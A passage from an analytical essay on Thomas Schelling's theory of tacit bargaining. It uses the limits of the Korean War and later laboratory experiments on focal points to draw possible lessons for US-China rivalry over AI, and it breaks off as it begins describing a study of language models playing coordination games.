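# Tacit bargaining and the limits of the Korean War, with their lessons for AI rivalry

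## The Korean War and the problem of keeping a war limited

The Korean War began on 25 June 1950, when North Korea invaded South Korea, and stopped with an armistice on 27 July 1953. The United States led a United Nations force that fought for the South. China fought for the North from the autumn of 1950, and the Soviet Union armed both. Strategists treat the conflict as the standard example of a limited war, in which the parties choose not to use some of the weapons they have or attack some of the targets and territory they could. The American economist Thomas Schelling made it his main example of tacit bargaining, in which rivals reach terms through their actions and expectations of each other, with little or no negotiation. His argument has recently found new readers among people worried about competition in artificial intelligence between the United States and China.

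The Korean War was limited for the outside powers but close to total for Koreans. Schnabel (1972), in *Policy and Direction*, the US Army's official history of the war's first year, wrote that none of the belligerents except the two Korean governments used its full military potential. The United States suffered more than 142,000 battle casualties, and Korean losses were far larger.

### The peninsula and the course of the war

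Korea is a peninsula shaped roughly like Florida, more than 500 miles long and 220 miles across at its widest. Rivers and mountains form its northern border, most of which is with Manchuria, the north-eastern region of China. The Yalu River, which empties into the Yellow Sea, forms the western part of this border. In the far north-east, Korea also bordered the Soviet Union for a few miles, near Vladivostok. Pusan, a large port on the south-eastern tip, is across the water from Japan, which American forces still occupied in 1950. The battlefield was therefore a corridor with a rear area at each end. The communist armies drew their supplies from Chinese and Soviet territory in the north, while the United Nations forces drew theirs from Pusan and Japan in the south.

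The border inside Korea dated only from 1945, when Japan, which had ruled the country for decades, surrendered in the Second World War. The United States proposed that American troops disarm the Japanese south of the 38th parallel and Soviet troops disarm them north of it. *Within Limits*, a short US Air Force history (Thompson and Nalty, 1996), points out that this line of latitude matched no natural feature on the ground. By 1948 there was a rival state on each side, Kim Il Sung's in the North with Soviet backing and Syngman Rhee's in the South with American backing. The North had at least 130,000 combat troops, plenty of tanks and heavy artillery, and 132 combat aircraft from the Soviet Union, while the South had about 100,000 soldiers and no tanks or heavy artillery.

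When the North attacked, the United Nations Security Council called on it to withdraw and then, on 27 June, asked member states to help the South. The Soviet Union could have vetoed both resolutions, but its delegate had walked out in a dispute over who should hold China's seat. The United Nations Command was formed on 24 July under the American general Douglas MacArthur, who answered to the US president rather than to the United Nations. Most of its troops were American or South Korean, but fifteen other countries sent combat forces, including Britain, Australia, Canada, Turkey and Thailand.

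The first months went badly for the South. On 5 July the first US ground unit in the fight, a battalion of perhaps 500 men, met a North Korean division twenty times its size, which overwhelmed it within hours. By August the defenders held only the Pusan perimeter, a pocket of land around the port. Then, on 15 September, MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, on the west coast near Seoul and far behind the North Korean lines, and the invading army collapsed. In October the United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel, now aiming to unify Korea, and advanced towards the Yalu.

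China had warned against this, and in October its troops, whom Beijing called volunteers, crossed the river into Korea. After some first engagements they broke off contact for about three weeks, then attacked in force on 25 November. The United Nations armies retreated down the peninsula and lost Seoul for a second time, but pushed north again from late January 1951. In April President Truman dismissed MacArthur, who had been publicly pressing for a wider war. Chinese offensives that spring failed to break the line. By the summer the front lay near the 38th parallel, where the war had started, and armistice talks opened at Kaesong in July. The two sides talked and fought for two more years, with heavy losses and little movement. The armistice of July 1953 ended the fighting, but no peace treaty followed.

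### Why the limits are a puzzle

Either side could have made this war much bigger. The United States had atomic bombs and the aircraft to reach Chinese cities. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and had air bases within range of Japan. Yet the United States did not bomb Manchuria or use atomic weapons, and the other side left Japan, Pusan and ships at sea largely alone. The two sides had signed no agreement to hold back. They did not negotiate for the first year, and when talks began they argued about a ceasefire line and the return of prisoners, not about which targets outside Korea were off limits.

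Fear of a larger war partly explains American restraint in Korea. Schnabel notes that Washington controlled field operations unusually closely, partly because it was short of forces and partly because a miscalculation might have brought on a full-scale war with the Soviet Union, China or both. Thompson and Nalty add that the Truman administration saw western Europe as the main object of Soviet ambitions and was unwilling to lose Europe for a victory in Asia.

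But fear only explains why a government would want some limit, not which limit it would choose. A government afraid of a wider war might have allowed bombing up to fifty miles beyond the Yalu, or a handful of small atomic bombs against troops, and called either one restraint. A government that holds back also needs some reason to think its enemy will keep holding back too, since otherwise it is giving away an advantage. Schelling tried to explain both how governments settle on a particular limit and why each expects the other to keep to it.

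Another possibility is that the two sides never shared any limits. Each may have stopped where it did for private reasons, such as a shortage of bombers, nervous allies, or other plans for the same weapons, and the result may only look like a bargain in hindsight. The limits alone don't show which explanation is right, because a tacit bargain would have left the same targets untouched. Telling them apart requires evidence of what each government expected of the other and whether it changed its own conduct as a result.

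### Schelling and his two books

Schelling (1921–2016) came to the study of war from economics. He worked on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme to rebuild western Europe, and then on the White House staff, so he was in government for most of the Korean War. He joined the faculty at Yale in 1953 and moved to Harvard in 1958, with a spell in between at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. He first wrote about the subject in a journal article, *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), which became the third chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In 2005 he shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics with the mathematician Robert Aumann for work on conflict and cooperation.

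Schelling's 1960 book starts from the premise that most conflicts are bargaining situations. Pure conflict, where anything that helps one side hurts the other by as much, is a special case that Schelling thought would arise only in something like a war of extermination. In all other conflicts the enemies also share an interest, if only in avoiding a disaster that would ruin them both. He suggested "the theory of precarious partnership" as an equally good name for his subject. The idea seemed as obvious to him then as it does now, but in a preface to the 1980 edition he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had been a defence minister in Britain's post-war Labour government. Strachey told him that until he read the book he had thought of conflict and common interest as separable, and had never grasped that they could be parts of a single structure.

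*Arms and Influence* (1966) is more about force itself. Its central idea is that the power to hurt is bargaining power, which a government can often use best by holding it in reserve. The book also has Schelling's longer discussion of Korea, and Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints much of it. In his account, the density of fire and manpower was comparable with that in the campaigns of the two world wars, but both sides observed a few specific limits and fought all out within them.

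He was fairly modest about what the theory could do. It assumes that governments calculate their advantages consistently, and he warned in 1960 that this might be either a good approximation of how they behave or a caricature. He also wrote that the limited war in Korea was better evidence that such wars are possible than his own reasoning was. Much of his case therefore depends on the history, so it matters whether he got it right.

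### Games, equilibria and coordination

Schelling took his basic vocabulary from game theory. A game is a situation in which each player's best choice depends on what the others will do. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. A coordination game has more than one equilibrium, and the players do well only if they arrive at the same one.

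Suppose a phone call between two friends, Ana and Ben, cuts out halfway through. Each can ring back or wait. If both ring, both get the engaged tone, and if both wait, nothing happens. Each gains 3 if they finish the conversation, but loses 1 for ringing back. In each cell of the table, Ana's result comes first and Ben's second.

| | Ben rings | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana rings** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
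| **Ana waits** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium Ana rings while Ben waits, and in another Ben rings while Ana waits. There is also a third, in which both choose at random with certain odds, but it leaves them worse off than either of these. In the first, Ana would rather Ben were the one paying, but she has no reason to change, because if she stops ringing while he is waiting she drops from 2 to 0. If each of them tosses a coin instead, they reconnect only half the time and average 1.25 each, which is less than the 2 that the caller gets when the matter is settled. So each of them would rather be the caller under a clear arrangement than have no arrangement.

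The numbers in the table don't determine which of them should call back, though. Most people would decide using a fact that isn't in the table, such as who placed the original call.

Schelling thought that enemies looking for a limit are in a similar position to Ana and Ben. Each side prefers a different limit, but both prefer almost any limit to none, and they need something outside the payoffs to settle on one. The comparison is loose, because Ana and Ben choose once without seeing each other, whereas armies choose again every day and can watch what the enemy does. That should make a limit easier to find, but it also lets each side test the limit a little at a time.

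### Why unwritten limits interest people who study AI

A formal agreement to restrain AI looks hard to get. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, wrote in June that he saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Some American analysts would not want one. One of them, writing for the defence-policy institute NIPP (2026), argued that Beijing favours such agreements because it intends to cheat while American law holds American companies to the terms. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, has published a more hopeful case, but even it suggests that sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic and that small practical steps, modelled on the Cold War hotlines, might do more.

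The two governments have taken some small steps. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). With so little written down, each government has to guess what the other thinks it has promised, which is close to the situation Schelling wrote about.

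The comparison with Korea could still mislead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars borrow Cold War ideas, reports that they tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a particular weapon. The incentives may also differ. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which both powers would be safer with restraint, yet each speeds up for fear of falling victim to the other.

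If he means that strictly, it is a serious problem for anyone hoping to copy Korea. In a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium of a single round is the one in which both break it. Ana wants to ring if she is sure that Ben is waiting, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma who is sure that the rival will keep a limit still wants to break it, even if the limit is made easier to recognise. Repetition can change this, provided that each side can see a breach and answer it, because breaking the limit today then means losing the other side's restraint tomorrow. The belligerents in Korea could usually see whether bombs had fallen on Manchuria or on Pusan, but a government may have no comparable way of seeing what a rival is doing inside a data centre.

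## How rivals settle on a limit without talking

Schelling set out his answer in chapter 3 of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He starts with people who want the same thing and only have to match each other's choices. He then considers people whose interests conflict, first without communication and then with it, and finally turns to armies. He could test the early cases with a questionnaire, but nobody can test a war that way, so his argument about the later cases rests partly on analogy.

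### Meeting someone without arranging it

Suppose a man loses his wife in a department store and they never agreed on where to meet. He can't simply go where he expects her to go, because she will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on, however long he thinks about it. Any place in the store would work if both of them expected to meet there, so each place is an equilibrium.

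The regress can stop if one place stands out so much that each of them is sure the other has noticed it and is reasoning the same way. Schelling called such a place a focal point, and it doesn't have to be convenient or fair.

Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) describes how John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone, ignoring details such as which desk in the store has a big sign. Schelling replied that any theorist's rule would enforce itself once everyone accepted it. People would still face the original problem of settling on the same rule.

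Schelling tried a set of puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample of people. In each puzzle, the players win only if their answers match.

| Puzzle | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one square in a grid of sixteen | Top left | 24 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Vote for the winner of a second ballot, when Robinson led Jones 29 to 28 in the first | Robinson | 20 of 22 |
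| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name any amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |

These results are much better than chance. Two randomly chosen players of the grid puzzle would match at least a third of the time, compared with one time in sixteen if everyone picked squares at random. In the best-known puzzle, the players had to meet somebody in New York City without knowing where or when. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, which Schelling thought might explain the choice of station.

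Standing out is not enough if several things stand out equally. In another puzzle, two parachutists land in different parts of an area and have to find each other using identical maps. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house, so any two of them would have met. Four chose a crossroads, and each picked a different one. When Schelling drew many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads. Even if houses are more noticeable than crossroads, two people who each pick one of three houses at random have only a one in three chance of meeting.

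Schelling also thought that the clue depends on who is looking for it. Mathematicians might meet at the centre of gravity of an oddly shaped field, but most other people wouldn't think of it. This raises a doubt about how he later used the idea, because his players probably had much more in common than the American and Chinese governments did in 1950.

### When each side wants a different outcome

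Rivals also disagree about which outcome they want, so Schelling changed the heads-or-tails puzzle. If both players choose heads, player A now gets $3 and player B gets $2. If both choose tails, A gets $2 and B gets $3. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. The payoffs are the same as in Ana and Ben's phone call, except that here the two players have to do the same thing.

As in the phone call, one equilibrium has both players choosing at random. If A chooses heads with probability p, B expects 2p from heads and 3(1 − p) from tails, and these are equal when p = 3/5. By the same reasoning, B chooses heads with probability 2/5. The players match with probability (3/5 × 2/5) + (2/5 × 3/5) = 12/25, or 48% of the time, and each earns $1.20 on average. This is slightly worse than if both tossed coins, because each player chooses their own favourite more often than the other's.

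In the sample, 16 of the 22 A's and 15 of the 22 B's chose heads. If we pair them at random, both choose heads about 50% of the time and both tails about 9% of the time.

| How the players choose | How often they match | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both randomise, in equilibrium | 48% | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Both toss fair coins | 50% | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| As Schelling's players chose | 58% | $1.66 | $1.25 |
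| Both always choose heads | 100% | $3.00 | $2.00 |

Only the A's really did substantially better than at random, though Schelling wrote that the players as a whole did. The B's as a group did no better than if everyone had tossed coins. Heads was still the better choice for each B. With 16 of 22 A's on heads, a B who chose heads could expect about $1.45, and one who held out for tails could expect about $0.82. The seven B's who held out kept the group's average down.

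A limit that favours one side can work in the same way. The other side would prefer a fairer limit, but a fairer limit is no use unless both sides expect it, and the alternative may be no limit at all. Schelling argued that the need to agree overrides the disagreement. He added that nobody wins these games by outsmarting the other player, since each loses unless they do exactly what the other expects.

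A should choose heads if the chance that B will is above 40%, but B should choose heads only if the chance that A will is above 60%. If matching on heads paid A $9 and B $1, and matching on tails paid the reverse, B would need to be more than 90% sure. The more unequal a limit is, the more confident the side it disfavors has to be that its rival will stop there, so a very unequal limit probably has to be very obvious too.

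The conflict of interest also seems to have made people in the sample less likely to match. When nothing was at stake except matching, 36 of 42 people chose heads, so two of them drawn at random would match about 75% of the time, compared with 58% when their interests conflicted. These groups are small, but later laboratory work supports the same conclusion. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) reports that conflicts of interest tend to weaken focal points.

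Some cues were strong enough that most people followed them even when they favoured someone else. In one game, three players labelled A, B and C each had to write the three letters in some order. If all three lists agreed, $3 went to the player whose letter came first, $2 to the second and $1 to the third. The order ABC gave C only $1, yet 14 of 16 C's wrote it, along with 9 of 12 A's and 10 of 12 B's. At those rates, about 55% of randomly formed trios would have agreed, compared with 3% if everyone had picked an order at random.

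In another game, two players each wrote down a claim on $100. If the claims totaled $100 or less, both got what they had asked for. Otherwise, neither got anything. Any split that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, including $99 and $1, but 36 of 40 people asked for $50.

A variant of Schelling's problem casts doubt on fairness as the reason they chose an equal split. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 have to cover a tax of $25 between them, and if their offers fall short, each pays the full $25. This is the same problem as dividing a refund of $25, so half each should be just as attractive as before. But most people split the tax in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family sizes and spending habits, most went back to equal shares, even though the sums of money hadn't changed.

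In the puzzle closest to war, two commanders have the same kind of map as the parachutists. Each wants as much ground as possible but would rather not fight. Each draws a line and sends troops to hold it. If the lines overlap or leave an appreciable gap, the armies clash. The map has several roads but only one river. Of the 22 people on one side, 14 drew their line exactly along the river, and so did 14 on the other side. (Schelling's footnote gives 23 as the size of the second group, but the number listed as avoiding the river implies 21.) Of the 56 possible pairings of opposing players who avoided the river, only one would have kept the peace.

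He took this as emphatic proof that the river was the right answer, and it was, in the sense that no other line was chosen nearly as often. But if we pair the commanders at random, only about two pairs in five avoid a battle. That would be a poor record for keeping the peace, though these players had only one try, unlike real armies.

### "If not here, where?"

All this may still matter once the two sides can talk, for a reason Schelling (1956) had already given in *An Essay on Bargaining*. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would take as little as $16,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale. But whatever price they are discussing, at least one of them would give way rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it, so the bargaining has what Schelling called "no resting place".

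Schelling's solution in 1956 was commitment. If the buyer makes a binding bet that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and the seller knows about it, the seller can only take the offer or leave it. In chapter 3, Schelling described how bargaining can also end without such a commitment, when the two sides stop at a point that both can see is different from the points around it.

His example is a negotiator who has been demanding 60% and has to come down. He can hold at 50%, because both sides recognise half as a natural place to stop. If he drops just one point further, to 49%, the other side will assume that he will keep sliding, because he can't explain why he would hold at 49% and not at 48%. At 50% he can at least ask, "If not here, where?", which is a weak argument but better than any he would have at another number.

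The same goes for a retreating army. If it falls back to the river, the enemy can expect it to make a stand there. If it falls back a few miles further, the enemy no longer has any particular place to expect it to stop. The river also helps the advancing army, which can push its enemy back that far without seeming to want the whole country, so the enemy has less reason to fight to the end. Schelling argued that an army needs an obvious stopping place for more than its defensive value, because a concession changes what the enemy expects next, and those expectations may matter more than the ground.

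Schelling thought ordinary bargaining showed the same pull. A car salesman who works out a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 is more or less asking the customer to knock off the $7.63. After long arguments over complicated formulas, governments often end up with equal shares or whatever they agreed last time. When they had to divide the costs of UNRRA, a relief agency of the 1940s, they settled on 1% of national product. The United States had wanted that formula, which Schelling admitted makes the example harder to interpret, since a round number and a powerful backer would have led to the same result.

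He also had a more formal argument, which Isoni and colleagues summarise. Suppose the negotiators have a deadline, and the rules for communicating treat them identically. Then there must be a last moment when both decide at once, without hearing from each other, and that is a tacit game. If both know how that game would end, neither will accept less in the talks beforehand than it would give them. The argument depends on both players knowing the solution to the final game, and the commanders' two-in-five success rate suggests that players often won't.

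### From puzzles to war

Schelling drew two conclusions about limited war. First, rivals who can't negotiate properly need limits of kind, which separate two different sorts of act, and can't rely on limits of degree, which pick one point on a continuous scale. Second, they have to let the situation determine much of the outcome. They may have to accept a limit that is unfair to one of them, or a pointless nuisance to both, because it is the only one both can recognise.

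His main example apart from Korea was poison gas. The major powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War had gas but did not use it on the battlefield. Many halfway rules were possible, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some might have been more even-handed than a complete ban, but each raises further questions about where, how much and who decides, and a government guessing at its enemy's intentions would have had no reason to pick that particular rule. "No gas" left much less to guess, which mattered because the two sides might have had only one chance to settle on the same rule.

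The example of gas is less clear-cut than he made it sound. He called the agreement largely tacit, though with antecedents, and one of these was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty prohibiting the use of gas in war. He also wrote that gas was not used in the war, but Japan used it in China, against an army that had little ability to retaliate in kind. So a clear line was probably not enough, and fear of retaliation mattered too. Still, that fear doesn't explain why the limit was no gas rather than a little.

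Schelling read other conflicts of his time the same way. In Korea, he saw limits in the coasts, the river on the northern border, and the division between atomic weapons and all others, and he thought the 38th parallel had drawn the two sides towards a stalemate there. In Indochina, the United States gave the French equipment but no people. He thought Washington could have added aircraft and still shown that it would go no further. If it had sent some ground troops, he thought, it would have found it harder to persuade anyone that it would send no more, because 20,000 soldiers is no more obvious a limit than 30,000.

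For the same reason, he was wary of the idea, popular in the 1950s, of retaliating at a time and place of one's own choosing. After a local attack, both sides at least know where the fighting is. If the other side retaliates somewhere else, the attacker has to work out what new limits the retaliator has in mind, and may not do so in time.

Some of Schelling's own puzzles seem to contradict his claim about limits of degree. Claims on $100 lie on a continuous scale, yet 90% of the players chose the same point. The negotiator who refuses to move from 50% has also chosen a point on a scale. Schelling would say that half differs in kind from its neighbours because it is symmetrical. That seems right, but it makes the distinction between kind and degree less sharp than his wording suggests. Whether rivals can settle on a limit depends on whether one point on the scale stands out from all the others.

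The puzzle about naming an amount of money is probably a better guide to how often this happens. Of the 41 players, 38 wrote a power of ten, but only 12 chose a million. Round numbers narrow the choice a lot but still leave too many candidates. A limit on the size of a bomb would have the same problem, unless something outside the scale, such as an earlier agreement, had already singled out one figure.

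None of this yet explains why a government would keep to a limit after finding it, particularly if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling's answer was that governments may respect the rules because, once someone breaks them, the two sides might not find new ones in time. Myerson has a small two-round game that makes this precise. The first round is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
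|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| **A attacks** | 50, 0 | 20, 20 |

If this were the whole game, both would attack. But they then play a second round with different payoffs, where holding back gives each player 50 if both do it, and attacking gives each 20 if both do it. Either result is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone does worse. Suppose both expect to hold back in the second round if nobody attacked in the first, and to attack otherwise. A player who attacks in the first round then gains 20 but gets 30 less in the second, so neither attacks. The threat is believable because a player who expects the other to attack in the second round does better by attacking too.

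The two players also have to agree on what counts as an attack. Myerson concludes from the game that deterring an enemy requires coordinating with that enemy. If the terms are vague, a government will be tempted to say that a particular case doesn't count. If two governments disagree about where a boundary lies, one may think it is defending the line while the other sees an attack, and each then punishes the other for a breach that neither meant to commit. Myerson thinks this is why states react so strongly to tiny violations of their borders. A weak response could lead everyone to expect that the state would give up much more.

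### How one side's announcement can be enough

Rivals often refuse to discuss limits in advance, and Schelling saw that this could be deliberate. In the 1950s the United States was threatening to answer local attacks with atomic weapons. The threat was more believable if Washington thought it could keep the resulting war limited. The Soviet government therefore had some reason to avoid discussing limits, so that Washington would stay afraid to carry out its threat. Similarly, one of Schelling's parachutists may prefer not to discuss a meeting place before they jump if he knows that the other will be careless with the plane once they have agreed on one.

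Rivals can settle on a limit even if only one of them is willing to talk. Suppose two parachutists are on a flight, and one remarks that if he ever had to meet somebody on the ground, he would head for the highest hill. The other thinks this is a stupid idea and hates climbing. Then the engine fails, and they have to jump and find each other. Both remember the hill, each knows the other remembers it, and neither has any other suggestion to go on, so they both climb it.

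Schelling tested something like this with a game in which two players had to choose the same letter out of five, each knowing only their own prizes. One player proposed the letter R, and the organiser then banned all further communication. For the player who heard the proposal, R was worth $2, while another letter was worth $5. Eight out of nine people in that position still chose R, the only letter anyone had mentioned.

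Even an objection may not undo a proposal like this, since it only proves that the objector heard it. A counterproposal would, because the players would then have two candidates and no way to choose between them. So a player may do best with a radio that can send but not receive. He can announce that he is staying where he is, and since he can't hear any other suggestion, his partner has to walk to him.

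The person who proposes R has no reason to lie about it, since he also loses if the letters don't match. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, a government that announces a limit might hope to break it while its rival keeps to it. The rival can still learn from the announcement where the line would be. Whether it believes the announcement depends on what each side could do about a breach and how soon it would find out.

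## What experiments show about coordination when interests conflict

Since 1960, economists have rerun Schelling's puzzles in laboratories, with cash prizes and comparison groups. Their results mostly support what he said about people who want the same outcome, but give less support to his claim that rivals will put their disagreement aside to reach a common outcome.

### Choosing freely and trying to match

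People may give the same answer to one of Schelling's puzzles just because each of them prefers it. If most people like heads better than tails, they will often match without thinking about each other. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested this in *The Nature of Salience* by putting the same questions to two groups. One group could answer however they liked. In the other, each person tried to give the same answer as an anonymous partner in the room. Geurts (2015) lists some of the results in *Common salience*, and the percentages imply groups of 88 and 90 people.

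| Question | Answer | Choosing freely | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose | 35.2% | 66.7% |
| Any colour | Blue | 38.6% | 27.8% |
| | Red | 33.0% | 58.9% |
| Any year | 1990 | 6.8% | 61.1% |
| Any positive number | 7 | 11.4% | 14.4% |
| | 1 | 4.5% | 40.0% |

People choosing freely picked blue most often, but most of those trying to match each other chose red. Asked for a year, the free choosers wrote down a wide range, most often 1971, perhaps because many of them were born around then. Most of those trying to match wrote 1990, which was probably the current year. Two people drawn at random from the matching group would have agreed on a year at least 38% of the time, compared with about 5% at most for two people choosing freely. So, as Schelling thought, people trying to match look for an answer that others will also be looking for, and it need not be the one they like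 best.

### A ten-cent difference

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, studied what happens when players want slightly different things. Two players each chose X or Y. When a match on either letter paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64% of the time. The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that matching on X paid one player $5 and the other slightly more, and matching on Y did the reverse. According to a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, the match rate fell to 38% when the larger prize was $5.10, well below the 50% expected from coin tosses. It was 46% when the larger prize was $6 and 47% when it was $10.

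Schelling's players had matched 58% of the time with prizes of $3 and $2, so his sample probably made focal points look stronger than they are. He expected people to accept the smaller share when the gain from coordinating was large compared with what they gave up. In this experiment, players could gain $5 by giving up ten cents, and they still matched less often than chance.

Perhaps people don't think very hard when only $5 is at stake. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tried larger prizes on 288 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student played one of six versions of the game, with 48 students in each, and made one choice between two slips of paper, marked A and B.

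| Size of prize | Match rate, equal prizes | Match rate, one player gets 20% more |
|---|---|---|
| About £0.50 | 75% | 50% |
| About £5 | 72% | 50% |
| About £15 | 96% | 50% |

When £15 was at stake and the players did not disagree about which letter was better, 47 of the 48 students chose A. When players did disagree, raising the money thirtyfold made no difference.

### Claiming objects on a table

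Experiments in which players divide up objects have given Schelling more support. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), two players saw a grid of squares with a base for each of them and some discs worth money. Each player secretly claimed discs. If both claimed any of the same discs, they both got nothing. Otherwise, each kept what they had claimed. In the simplest games there were two discs, one nearer each base, so the obvious rule was to take the nearer one. For comparison, the experimenters also ran games with each disc equally far from the two bases.

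The table gives the share of the available money that players would earn on average if paired at random.

| Values of the two discs | One disc nearer each player | Discs equally far from both |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Conflict weakened the cue here too, but it took a much larger conflict before the cue no longer clearly helped. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, over three-quarters of players on each side claimed the disc nearer to them, including the players whose near disc was worth less. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, the benefit of having a near disc was too small to distinguish from chance.

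Closeness may be a stronger cue than a letter of the alphabet, but that can't fully explain the difference, because A produced 96% matching when the prizes were large and equal and still failed as soon as they were unequal. The meaning of the cue may matter more. "Take what is nearer to you" resembles ordinary rules about who owns what, whereas the letter X gives nobody a reason to think that one player deserves the extra money. The letter games also presented each option as a division of money, which draws attention to who gets more. Schelling's commanders dividing a map faced a situation more like the disc game.

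The review describes a later game that helps separate the effect of unequal payoffs from the effect of disagreement about where to meet. A husband and wife want to meet for dinner but can't talk beforehand, and both possible restaurants serve pizza, which she enjoys more than he does. The outcome is unequal wherever they meet, but neither of them prefers one restaurant to the other. Even with payoffs of 17 and 4, players coordinated more often in this game than when each had a different favourite. Inequality reduced coordination somewhat, but disagreement about where to meet reduced it more. A lopsided limit may therefore be easier to settle on if the side it disfavors has no better limit to hope for.

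Communication also helped a lot. In a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, which the review covers, the two players preferred different outcomes, each worth 600 points to the player who preferred it and 200 to the other. Pairs reached the first player's favourite 19% of the time. This rose to 62% when the first player chose earlier, even though the second player couldn't see the choice, and to 96% when the first player could send a non-binding message. This is good evidence for Schelling's claim that rivals can coordinate when only one of them speaks.

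Cues seem to matter less when both sides can bargain. When players of the disc game had 90 seconds to make and change their claims in full view of each other, they first made sure no money was wasted, then made the shares as equal as they could. Position mostly decided who got the larger share when the discs could not be divided evenly. Schelling had expected the same cues to work in open bargaining, and they did, but only after the players dealt with efficiency and equality.

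### Step-by-step reasoning and team reasoning

Economists have two main explanations of how people find focal points. One is level-k reasoning, in which each player imagines a partner who thinks one step less than they do. A level-0 player ignores the partner and picks whatever is attractive. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on.

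In the game with $5 and $5.10, suppose that a level-0 player chooses the outcome that pays them more with a probability p slightly above 50%. A level-1 partner expects 5p from giving way and 5.10(1 − p) from holding out, so giving way is better if p is above 5.10/10.10, or 50.5%. If p is 52%, level-1 players give way, and when two of them meet they fail to coordinate because each chooses the outcome that pays the other more. If the larger prize is $6, the threshold rises to 54.5%, so the same players hold out and again fail to coordinate.

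This fits the results. At $5.10, the players who would earn more from X were less likely to choose it, and at $6 and $10 most players on both sides chose their own favourite. It also explains how players could match less often than by chance. If a fraction q of the players hold out for their own favourite and the rest give way, two players match only when one holds out and the other gives way. This has probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. A match rate of 38% is about what we would expect if three-quarters of the players gave way.

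In team reasoning, each player asks "what should we do?" rather than "what will my partner do?" They look for a rule that would serve both players if both followed it, then do their own part. This explains why people choose the number 1, or the only house on a map, even if nobody picks such things naively.

Neither team reasoning nor level-k reasoning explains every result. Isoni and colleagues (2019) describe two games by Faillo and colleagues in which players had to choose the same one of three divisions of money. In one game, the divisions were 10 and 9, 9 and 10, and 9 and 9. The equal division was chosen by 69% of players, as team reasoning predicts, although level-k reasoning predicts that nobody above level 0 would choose it. In the other game, the third division was 9 and 8. It was still the only one without a mirror image, and if both players had chosen it, they would have earned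 9 and 8 for certain, compared with an average of 4.75 each from picking at random between the other two. Only 5.6% chose it, which fits level-k reasoning but seems inconsistent with team reasoning.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, found that people can overlook a good focal point even when their interests agree. Students at the University of California, San Diego, won $5 if they and a partner chose the same card. When the cards named James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When they named Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% chose Shanghai, and the two presidents got 33% and 29%. Yet when other students were asked to find the odd one out, 92% picked Shanghai. The famous names seem to have led people to guess which one their partner would think of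 first instead of looking for a rule. Rivals could likewise overlook a limit that is the only one of its kind if several other limits are better known.

People probably use both team reasoning and level-k reasoning, with conflict pushing them towards guessing what the other player will do. Van Elten and Penczynski found more team reasoning when players' interests agreed and more level-k reasoning when they conflicted. Framing also matters, since Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, found signs of team reasoning in disc games despite the conflict. They also found that some players whom the layout favoured did not take the advantage, and such generosity can prevent coordination just as greed can.

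### Language models as players

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also play these games. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (January 2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues gave these models 28 multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had earlier put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A score of 1 means the answers matched no more often than they would by chance, and on a question with five options, a score of 5 means they matched every time.

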